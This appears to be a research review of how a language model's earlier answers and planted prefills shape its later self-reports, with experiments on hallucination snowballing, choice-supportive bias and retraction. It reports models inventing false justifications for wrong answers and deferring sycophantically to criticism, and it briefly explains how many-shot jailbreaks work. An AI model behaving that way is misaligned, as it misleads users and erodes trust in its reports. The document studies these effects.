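# How language models' earlier statements about themselves shape their later self-reports

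## How an earlier statement can reach a later answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers train it first on an enormous body of human writing and then to reply as a helpful assistant, which produces chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users often ask these chatbots whether they are cautious, what they like, and how they would act if something went wrong. Researchers ask such questions too, sometimes with questionnaires from personality psychology, and treat the replies as evidence of how the model will behave.

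A model's self-reports usually follow other answers it has given in the same conversation, and any of those answers may shape them. On factual questions, language models tend to defend an answer they gave earlier, even a false one. If they do the same when describing themselves, a long self-description may be consistent because the later answers follow the first few. This is hard to check by reading the conversation, because a model with a settled character would also give consistent answers.

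### What the model receives at each turn

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This distribution is written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is all the text so far, or the *context*. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program uses the model to hold a conversation. The program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. When the reply is complete, the program appends the user's next message and repeats the process. The context grows as the conversation goes on, and the model's own replies make up a good part of it.

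When the model answers the tenth question, it processes the whole transcript, including its first answer, which appears as text labeled as the assistant's. It does not consult a separate memory of what it meant by that answer. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout the chat. Software stores some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but processing the same text again would reproduce them.

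Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person keeps the same object in mind throughout the game, but a chatbot that agrees to think of an object need not have picked one, since it can produce each yes or no to fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

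The model's *own turn* is the part of a transcript labeled as the model's, whoever wrote it. A researcher can type a sentence there, and the model will continue from it as if it had written the sentence itself. Such text is called a *planted statement* or a *prefill*.

A model's past words are roughly like any other text in its input, though some evidence suggests that the model processes them differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts, and measured how widely it spread its predictions for the next token. Its predictions were markedly more certain when the text was its own. The other four models showed the same pattern when tested on their own text, but the base version of Llama, which had gone through only the first stage of training, did not. The difference was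 larger in larger models and close to zero in models of about two billion parameters. A planted statement may therefore be an imperfect substitute for one that the model wrote itself.

A *fresh session* is a new conversation in which none of the model's earlier answers are visible. A first answer can influence a tenth only through the context, so a fresh session prevents that influence. An earlier answer can still enter the new context if a user repeats it, as in "you told me yesterday that you were cautious", or if a memory tool adds notes saved from an earlier conversation.

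Most chatbots send the model the full history by default. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested what happens when a program sends less. They took real chat logs and had four models answer the later messages under several conditions. In one condition, the models saw everything the user had written, but a placeholder replaced each earlier reply. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-5, fell only modestly. Models often did better with one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies than with the full replies, partly because they tended to rehash the full text. Models given the full replies also carried over details that no longer applied. In one conversation, a user asked for code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a UMAP distance setting from its old reply into the new code,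 which introduced a bug. The code was correct when the old reply was left out.

The replies in the main experiment came from the logs, so the models were continuing from text that was labeled as theirs but that they had not necessarily written. The leftover distance setting is a small effect, but the earlier code produced it without anyone asking the model to be consistent with that code.

### A conversation about caution

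Suppose a user opens a chat by asking a model whether it is a cautious decision-maker. The model answers yes, it likes to weigh things up before acting. After discussing a recipe and a spreadsheet, the user asks whether the model would take a coin toss that pays $120 or nothing over a certain $50. The model answers that, as a cautious decision-maker, it would prefer the $50.

Both answers are *self-reports*, statements a model makes about its own traits, preferences, states or likely behaviour. The second refers back to the first, but that does not show whether the first helped produce it. To find out, a researcher has to run the same conversation again with the first answer removed or reversed and everything else unchanged. Suppose the model refuses the toss 90% of the time with the cautious answer in place and 60% of the time without it (these figures are invented). The difference of 30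 percentage points is a *commitment effect*, the change in a later answer caused by an earlier statement in the model's own turn.

Under this definition, a commitment effect can go in either direction, so it would still count if an early claim to be cautious made later answers bolder. *Hardening* is the narrower case in which the effect makes later self-reports more uniform, more confident or harder to change. In the example, the model would show hardening if it turned down a whole series of gambles that it would otherwise have answered inconsistently, or if it kept refusing after the user pointed out that the toss is worth $60 on average.

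Researchers usually hope to find *stable self-knowledge*, meaning self-reports that recur in separate conversations and correctly predict what this particular model does. Recurrence alone is not enough, because a model could call itself cautious in every new conversation because its training text describes AI assistants that way, and then bet freely when a task allows it. The self-report must also be specific to the model. A claim to be polite would be true of almost any chatbot, so it can predict behaviour well without showing any knowledge of the model that made it.

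### Five explanations for the refusal

There are at least five explanations for why a model that has called itself cautious might then refuse the coin toss. They predict different results when a researcher alters the transcript.

The early statement may have had no effect on the later answer. On the *stable disposition* explanation, training gave the model a lasting tendency towards caution, which produced both the early statement and the later refusal. The model should then still refuse when the early statement is deleted or reversed, and in a fresh session. A large commitment effect would be evidence that this explanation is incomplete, though a model could have a real tendency that its own statements also influence.

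*Copying* is the most mechanical of the alternatives. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain components called attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now appears again, one head has already marked B as preceded by A, and the other finds B by that mark and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a pair makes "sat" more likely. Similarly, if "Yes" followed the end of one question in a chat, the end of the next question can make "Yes" more likely.

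Simple copying predicts the wrong answer in the example, because a model that merely repeated its "yes" would accept the coin toss. Pairs of questions where "yes" to one implies "no" to the other are therefore an easy way to detect copying. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran a test of this kind with questions about the world, not about the model. The study planted a Yes or a No as a model's answer to one question about a thing ("Is chess a sport?") and measured the shift in its answer to another question about the same thing. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, and neither included an instruction to be consistent. If models simply repeated the word, a Yes would nearly always raise the chance of a second Yes. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow instructions), it did so for fewer than half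 of the question pairs.

Some of the opposite shifts make sense, since a model that has classed chess as a sport has some reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby. But plain copying does not predict them. A looser kind of copying is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues argue that the same heads also complete patterns whose parts are only similar, which could lead a model from "cautious" to "the sure thing" even though the two share no words. Their evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

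The *coherence* explanation is that models learn from documents that rarely contradict themselves within a few paragraphs. If a man tells an interviewer that he never gambles, the text is unlikely to show him accepting a bet two lines later without comment, so a model trained on such documents gives that contradiction a low probability. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) explains hallucination snowballing this way. In snowballing, a model makes further false claims to support an earlier false answer. Once the model has written "Yes" or "No", the word remains in the context, and a coherent continuation has to justify it.

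On this view, the effect should be strong where two answers would openly contradict each other, and absent where the first implies nothing about the second. For example, calling itself cautious should not make a model more likely to say it prefers prose to poetry. A line such as "I have thought about it again" should also weaken the effect of the earlier answer, since a coherent text can contain a change of mind if the change is explicit.

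Each statement in a transcript is a clue to what sort of speaker is talking, and a model can use these clues for *character inference*. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot keeps open a range of characters who could have written the text so far, rather than settling on one at the outset. The range narrows as the dialogue proceeds, much as the possible objects do in twenty questions. Their discussion concerns models before assistant training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a model in which assistant training shifts a probability distribution over possible assistants without reducing it to one, and the earlier conversation shifts it further. The essay uses this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gets the chatbot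 to comply with the next one. On this account, the examples work because they are overwhelming evidence about what this assistant does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their model covers.

If character inference occurs, a statement should influence answers that it does not logically constrain. For example, if the training text tends to portray cautious people as tidy, a model that has called itself cautious should become more likely to call itself tidy. Further statements that suggest the same character should strengthen the effect.

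The remaining explanation comes from research on human confidence. On so-called second-order accounts, people judge whether a decision was right partly from the fact that they made it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, suggest something similar for language models: a visible earlier answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it. Call this *choice as a stand-in*. The idea suits chatbots rather well, because a transcript often keeps an answer and loses the grounds for it. Some products discard the model's written reasoning to save space and retain only the reply. (The idea has a human relative in self-perception theory, on which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, whereas dissonance theory appeals to discomfort at inconsistency.)

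An earlier answer that stands in for the model's reasons should matter most when the model can't recover those reasons, and less when it can easily work them out again. It should also matter only if the answer counts as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues have results on both points, again for factual questions. They had a model answer a two-option question and then give a final answer, with its first answer either visible or hidden. The model was less likely to switch when its first answer was visible, but the difference disappeared when the instructions credited that answer to another model of similar size. In a separate test, the researchers asked which of two numbers is even and planted the wrong answer. The model overturned it about three times in four, whereas plain copying would have preserved the error. This fits the first point, since the model can easily work out which number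 is even.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers similar evidence. The confidence that models stated in words better predicted whether they would later stand by an answer than whether the answer was right. However, neither result rules out every alternative to the stand-in explanation. If models instead infer the speaker's character from the earlier statement, attributing that statement to someone else should also weaken its effect on self-reports, because another speaker's statement is a poor clue to the present speaker's character.

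For the coin toss, the predictions come apart as follows.

| Explanation | The early answer now reads "No, I am not cautious" | The early "yes" now belongs to another speaker | The later question is about tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | Still refuses | Still refuses | No effect |
| Copying (plain) | Repeats "no", so refuses more often | Effect remains | Leans towards "yes" |
| Coherence | Leans towards accepting | Effect mostly goes | No effect |
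| Character inference | Leans towards accepting | Effect mostly goes | An effect, if the traits go together in the training text |
| Choice as a stand-in | Leans towards accepting, less so if the reasons are in view | Effect goes | No effect |

These are tendencies, and more than one explanation may hold in the same model. Copying and character inference can both be correct, because copying describes a mechanism and character inference describes what that mechanism achieves. For example, attention heads that match loosely similar patterns could help a network infer who is speaking.

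### Two characters and a run of yeses

Character inference is the only one of the explanations that lends itself to exact calculation. In a simple example, only two characters could be speaking, one cautious and one bold, and they are equally likely at the start. A researcher asks a series of questions about caution, all worded so that "yes" is the cautious reply. The cautious character says yes to each with probability 0.8, and the bold one with probability 0.2. For a given character, each answer is independent of the others.

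Before any answer, the chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the program draws a yes, the probability that the cautious character is speaking rises, by Bayes' rule, to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.50 = 0.80, and the chance that the next answer is yes becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second yes raises the probability of the cautious character to (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.68, or about 0.94, and the chance of a third yes to about 0.76. More yeses bring the chance of another yes closer to 0.80 but never above it, because even the cautious character says no a fifth of the time. In a new session, the chance of a yes is 0.50 again, regardless of earlier conversations.

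This small model shows that answers can harden without pride or any wish to be consistent. Its answers grow more confident, from 0.50 to 0.68 to 0.76. They also grow more uniform, with two answers agreeing 68% of the time within a conversation and 50% of the time across separate conversations. Finally, they become harder to reverse. After one yes, it takes one contrary answer to return to 0.50, and after two yeses it takes two.

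A program that draws its answers one at a time, updating after each, produces every possible series of answers with the same probability as a program that secretly picks a character at the start and keeps to it. A reader therefore can't tell from a finished transcript which program produced it. The difference shows only when someone goes back and regenerates part of the conversation, as in twenty questions.

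Do actual models update like this? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a close relative of the two-character calculation. They filled a chat history with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the assistant's turn holds the Yes or No that fits a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. For half of the statements the fitting answer was No, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character, and fitted the formula

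log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of earlier answers, b is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence and α is a discount on long histories. In the two-character calculation b is 0, γ is the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.39) and α is 0, so that each yes adds the same amount. Real models update more slowly than that. With α at 0.5, for instance, four answers would carry only twice the weight of one.

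With an added term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on data not used to fit it. But this result is for averages over many prompts, in small models given histories in which every planted answer pointed the same way. An ordinary chat, with one or two remarks about caution among much else, is a weaker and messier case.

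The effect of an early statement depends heavily on the starting odds. If assistant training has already made the cautious character 99% likely, the chance of a yes is 0.79 before any answer, 0.80 after one yes, and 0.78 after a planted no. Fresh sessions and long conversations then give nearly the same result, so the stable disposition explanation is the limiting case of character inference. This suggests that commitment effects should be largest on questions that training left open, which for a chatbot probably include many about its own tastes and temperament.

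When the two characters start out equally likely, the move from 0.50 to 0.76 is correct for a system whose task is to predict how the transcript continues, because 76% of transcripts that open with two yeses continue with a third. But the first yes was an accident of sampling. If the same model is asked the same ten questions in two conversations, it may well answer yes to about eight of them in one and about two in the other, and each set of answers will look like a personality. The even chance at the start holds across conversations. To see it, a researcher has to ask the first question many times, in a fresh session each time.

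## Experiments on factual answers

Most experiments on how a language model treats its own earlier answers use questions of fact. A question about a prime number or a city has a correct answer, so researchers can see when a model has kept an answer it should have dropped. They can't check a model's claim that it is cautious in the same way. The factual experiments also have the best controls so far, and some can distinguish between explanations for a commitment effect.

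### The snowballing questions of 2023

In 2023, the usual explanation for hallucinations (false statements that a model writes as fluently as true ones) was that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some hallucinations came instead from snowballing, in which a model makes false claims to support a wrong answer it has already given, and that the model would reject those claims if asked about them separately. To test this, they needed questions that models often got wrong and whose wrong answers required a specific false claim as support.

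The experiment used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each question in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and all the numbers were prime. Each question in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Anyone who answers one of these questions wrongly and then has to explain the answer must invent a factorization, a senator or a flight.

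ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 17%. Both models nearly always answered before explaining, with Yes or No as the first token in 98.40% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.67% of GPT-4's. When the answer was wrong, they always went on to justify it.

For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. They tested the false claims from all three sets this way. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, rejected 94%.

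Because the claims in this check were all false, a model that simply tends to say no to short factual questions would seem to recognize its mistakes. The same tendency could have produced the original error on the prime numbers. It can't explain the answers about the senators and the flights, where the models first said yes and then said no in the new session.

The order of answer and explanation matters because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A person using trial division to show that 9677 is prime would try the 25 primes up to 97. A model that opens with "No" has had only one step to do the equivalent. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results that, given standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer can solve sufficiently large problems of this kind in one step. The first word is therefore close to a guess, which the model then has to justify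 in its explanation. If the model writes out the divisions first, its answer can depend on them.

The researchers tried this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. The models then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. But about 95% of the replies that GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim. The early mistake was now one of the reasoning steps. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and made up a third flight that it rejected when asked about it separately.

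### What happens when models reason first

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, which has made this order standard. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three question sets on these models, and the questions might now be too easy to be useful. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tried to repeat the snowballing design with their own questions but got at most one usable error. They switched to SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions, and gave 200 of them to three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B.

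The three models produced 111 answers in which a wrong fact came first and further claims built on it. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. For the reasoning model, it fell from 100% to 42.1%, though on only 19 answers. On its own, this looks like snowballing, where the first mistake causes later ones.

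However, a different wrong fact reduced later errors just as well. After the correct fact, 54.6% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 60.8% after a new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked each question afresh, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases, so there was hardly any suppressed knowledge for the early mistake to override. Selection may also explain part of the drop in errors. The researchers had picked these answers because they contained follow-on claims, so almost any new continuation might have contained fewer errors. The result doesn't contradict the 2023 study, whose questions were about things the models could check. But it does mean that a chain of errors isn't enough to show snowballing, and that the test needs the separate session.

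A reasoning model's working is part of its context, so an early statement there can influence the rest, just as an opening "No" did in 2023. *TuringSpace* (2026) studied this effect in open-weight reasoning models, whose full working is available to researchers, as they attempted visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Decisive wrong beliefs usually formed within the first few steps. The working included at least one challenge to the belief in 89.4% of the attempts, but the model had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. Sometimes a model worked out all or most of the correct solution, then returned to its first idea and invented evidence for it.

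Longer reasoning may make this worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question on which the model gpt-oss-20b began uncertainly and, given more time, recalled or made up details until it was confident of a wrong answer. As the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, the eventual wrong answer tended to appear earlier in it. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found that reasoning that identified and corrected a false premise was uncommon, but more common in larger models.

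In one study, larger models made fewer errors, but each error did more damage to what followed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers and compared how often a claim was unsupported after another unsupported claim and after a supported one. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the ratio between the two rates rose with size from 1.08 to 1.71. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because 74% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the gap in percentage points also grew, from roughly 6 to roughly 21 when calculated from the reported figures.

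Neighbouring claims tend to be about the same thing, so an obscure topic could produce two errors in a row without the first causing the second. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. A more direct test used a stronger model to help adjust the original model's word choices between one false claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

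Another study, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), examined the moment when a model settles on an answer. In 18 instruction-tuned models, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations occurred even though the correct answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 at that moment. The share was higher in larger models. In these cases, the model had in effect settled on one continuation by the second token. This resembles the two-character calculation, where the odds are no longer even after an accidental first "yes".

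### Withdrawing a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied how often models take back a wrong answer without prompting. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted elsewhere, for example by naming a different birthplace when asked where Clinton was born. Then they put each of these answers back in the model's own turn and let the model continue.

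A *retraction* is an immediate acknowledgement that the answer was wrong, whether or not a better one follows. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On a harder set, which named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 15%. Between 77% and 99% of the retractions were of answers that were in fact wrong.

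Short responses partly explain why the models rarely retract wrong answers. On the first set of questions, Llama stopped writing right after its answer in 74% of cases, leaving no text in which to retract it. But Qwen almost never stopped there, and it still retracted only 11% of its errors.

To find out what distinguished the retracted answers, Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It learned to tell right from wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions, using the activations just after each answer. On the new answers, the probe predicted retraction much better than correctness, which it predicted fairly poorly. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. In their account, the activations just after a wrong answer often resemble those after a right one, even though the model identifies the error when asked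 in a separate conversation.

They then changed that state directly. They took the average activations after correct trivia answers, subtracted the average after incorrect ones, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference at the last token of the new answer. A push towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. With a push towards "correct", they retracted almost none. (Later experiments have looked for an internal direction that carries an earlier answer forward.)

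So the internal state after an answer helps determine whether the model withdraws it. It is less clear that giving the answer produced that state. Yang and Jia did not test the same name presented as someone else's suggestion, and whatever led the model to say "Hillary Clinton" may also have made its internal state represent the answer as correct. They excluded reasoning models because these often write things like "Wait, no" while exploring alternatives. In the visual puzzles in *TuringSpace*, such doubts rarely led to a change, which suggests that these remarks are a poor measure of retraction.

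### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues dealt with this problem by varying whether the model could see its answer. Their main experiment used Google's Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. One question offered 16.8 and 25.3 as options for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The researchers set the wrong options far enough from the right ones that the model would be correct about three times in four.

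After the model chose an answer, a second message gave it advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictitious. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer, and the message listed the adviser's accuracy at one of six levels from 50% to 100%. In the shown condition, the model's first answer appeared in the transcript. In the hidden condition, "xx" replaced it, and the message included a note about the replacement. Each question was tested with all 36 combinations of advice, accuracy level and condition.

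The researchers could record the model's first answer and the probability the model gave it, then remove every trace of that answer from the next prompt. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, who remember what they chose. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to match how often the model was right, then used them as a measure of its confidence.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is *choice-supportive bias*, in which seeing that one chose an answer makes one more confident in it and less ready to change it. The results varied considerably with the kind of advice.

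| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer shown | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | close to 0% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.) Without opposing advice, a model that could see its first answer never changed it. With the answer hidden and no advice, it changed about one answer in eight because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. Its confidence in that condition was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average error of 0.001. With the answer visible and no advice, its confidence was too high by 0.21, even though it had learned nothing new about the city.

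Other models behaved similarly. The gap between the hidden and shown conditions was 16.7 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 for GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, even though it reasons before answering. The rates were 42.6% with the answer hidden and 18.1% with it shown, from 150 questions per condition.

### Three controls

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the model copied the letter it saw without using the question. They asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a task it could do perfectly, and planted wrong answers. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted answers and 8.8% of its own.

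This is strong evidence against blind copying, but weaker evidence against a milder form, in which the model gives a visible letter some extra weight but can still choose a different answer when that answer is clear. The model kept a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it otherwise never failed, although the advice in some trials will have contributed to that.

Another possibility is that models give text in the prompt priority over what they learned in training. On the latitude questions, the prompt contained the first answer but not the knowledge needed to check it. A separate experiment by Sadi and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They placed a false statement among true ones, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and used worked examples to tell the model to answer only from the text. Nearly all of the small transformers they tested repeated the falsehood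 at least 93% of the time, even for facts they had got right without the text.

Kumaran and colleagues therefore invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the information needed to check an answer was in the same place as the answer itself. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. This effect was about the same size as before, so a general preference for text in the prompt can't explain it.

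The experiment with invented cities is also some evidence against the stand-in explanation. That explanation predicts a smaller effect when the reasons are in view, but the effect didn't shrink noticeably. The latitudes may have been hard to use, since the model got only 76% of these questions right even with the full list in view. The even-number task, where checking was easy, fits the stand-in explanation better.

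The remaining control was an *attribution swap*, which presents the same earlier answer as either the model's own or someone else's. When the second message credited the answer to another model, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect disappeared.

This result is the hardest to explain as copying or anchoring, because the visible letter was the same and only its stated source changed. Gemma gave weight to the answer when it was presented as its own and ignored it when it was attributed to another model, which is the reverse of what good reasoning would produce. A model's own earlier answer gives it almost no new information, since it can work from the same question with the same weights. Another model's answer might have helped, because it is at least a second opinion.

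Some of the difference may come from the wording of the new message, which described the other model's accuracy as unknown, whereas the original message said nothing about the reliability of Gemma's own first answer. The swap also doesn't distinguish between coherence, character inference and choice as a stand-in, because all three predict a weaker effect.

### Why the same model caves in

This stubbornness may surprise people who have used chatbots, which often give way at the first objection. Gemma did so too in the same experiment when its answer was hidden. It switched 85% of the time when the adviser disagreed, much more often than the advice justified.

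Bayes' rule gives the justified amount. If the model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, its confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.75 and a = 0.70, the result is 0.56, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. It should ignore an adviser who is right 50% of the time, since that is no better than a coin flip. But Gemma sided with such an adviser more than half the time unless Gemma's own initial confidence was above 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, that threshold was 0.96.

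Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, averaged over the levels of accuracy. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. For agreeing advice, it was only 1.1. The researchers therefore doubt that the overreaction is ordinary sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with whoever is talking to them. They would expect sycophancy to inflate the effect of agreeing advice as much as that of opposing advice. They suggest that training on human preferences may still have made models too deferential to criticism.

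Stubbornness and caving in can coexist because they are separate effects that push confidence in opposite directions. For the model with confidence 0.75 and an opposing adviser who is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a drop of about 0.19, to 0.56. With the first answer hidden, the model overreacts by a factor of 2.58, so its confidence drops by about 0.48, to 0.27, and it switches. With the answer visible, its confidence first rises by 0.21, to 0.96. It then overreacts by a factor of about 2.0, so its confidence drops by 0.38, to 0.58, which is close to the correct value, and it keeps its answer. This calculation applies averages to a single case, but it agrees with the overall pattern, in which the two errors nearly cancelled when Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed.

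These effects do not necessarily cancel out in other models. When GPT-4o could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer 0.7% of the time without advice and 83.8% of the time when the adviser disagreed. When the answer was hidden, the rates were 35.2% and 87.9%. Seeing its earlier answer therefore made GPT-4o much less likely to change it without advice, but only slightly less likely when the adviser disagreed.

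Even an objection that gives no reason can lead a model to change its answer. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) describes a business task in which the user suggests a price and then asks "Are you sure?" about the model's recommendation. Claude often dropped its recommendation and adopted the user's price, even when it was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously.

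The same distinction matters for self-descriptions. Suppose a model calls itself cautious, the user replies that it seems bold, and the model agrees. Its first statement may still have strongly influenced everything it said before the objection. A researcher who tests for hardening only by arguing with the model could miss this effect, so it helps to ask again in neutral terms as well.

### Favouring the chosen option

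In the latitude experiment, the bias affected how firmly the model held an answer. It can also affect how a model describes the options it chose between. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in 19 models with two tasks adapted from psychology.

In one memory task, 17 of the models chose between two options in each of five pairs. Each option had ten good or bad features, such as very comfortable seats or an unidentified rattling sound. The models then had to say which feature belonged to which option. The full list was still in the conversation, so a perfect score was possible, but most models were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than of those they had rejected. Larger models in the same family generally showed less bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. The GPT models tended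 to attribute bad features to the chosen option too, which looks more like a tendency to assign it features of any kind than a tendency to favour it.

In the other task, which did not depend on memory, a model picked one of two candidates for a position. A second instance of a model was told of the decision and interpreted each candidate's neutral traits, which had been assigned at random. GPT-4o then scored the interpretations from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The 284 university-educated people who took a similar test did no better than many of the models, averaging 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the other.

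Zhuang and colleagues also changed the prompt's wording from a candidate "was chosen" to the candidate "was chosen by you". The average score of the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and that of the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, so the gap between them grew from 3.9 points to 5.8. The size of this increase is uncertain because the reported tests compare the two candidates under each wording but don't compare the two wordings.

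Like the attribution swap, this suggests that ownership matters, but here a large bias remained without it. The simplest explanation is that being chosen suggests someone was the better candidate, whoever chose them. A model that interprets their neutral traits favorably may be making an ordinary inference. Only the additional gap under "by you" could be an effect of ownership, and on these figures it accounts for about a third of the total.

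### From latitudes to self-reports

Of these experiments, only those in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* asked models about themselves, and only in part. A model answered a question and, in response to a separate prompt, rated its confidence, which is a kind of self-report even when the question is about something else. Later the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The researcher tested four ordinary models on two sets of questions. In seven of the eight combinations, confidence rated on a verbal scale predicted the later choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models gave their answers showed such a gap in only two. Four reasoning models showed a similar difference between stated confidence and correctness.

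The ratings were a weak guide to the facts, but they gave some accurate information about what the model would do next. A self-report can therefore be informative about the model even when it is a poor judgement about the world.

The method of the latitude experiment carries over to self-reports more directly than its results do. A researcher can show or hide a model's earlier self-description, or attribute it to another speaker, as with an earlier answer about Ban Pa Sak. The results also suggest looking for an effect where the model is unsure. The model was more likely to change its answer when its initial confidence was lower, and the researchers had chosen questions it was unsure about. Among self-reports, the closest match is a question that training has left open, such as one about temperament.

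The size of the effect is harder to carry over to self-reports, because the tasks differ. Gemma answered the same question twice, with the same two options, whereas a user who hears that a model is cautious usually asks a different question next, such as whether it would take a bet. An effect on the repeated question doesn't guarantee one on the new question. The snowballing study is closer to this case, since one wrong answer led to new claims, but those claims directly supported the answer. The best factual evidence that the effect spreads further may be *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)*, a preregistered study posted on the forum LessWrong. It found that a model was more likely to get later questions wrong when its history contained wrong answers to earlier ones. The effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to match its earlier accuracy. Character inference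 predicts this spread, because a run of mistakes suggests that the speaker is unreliable.

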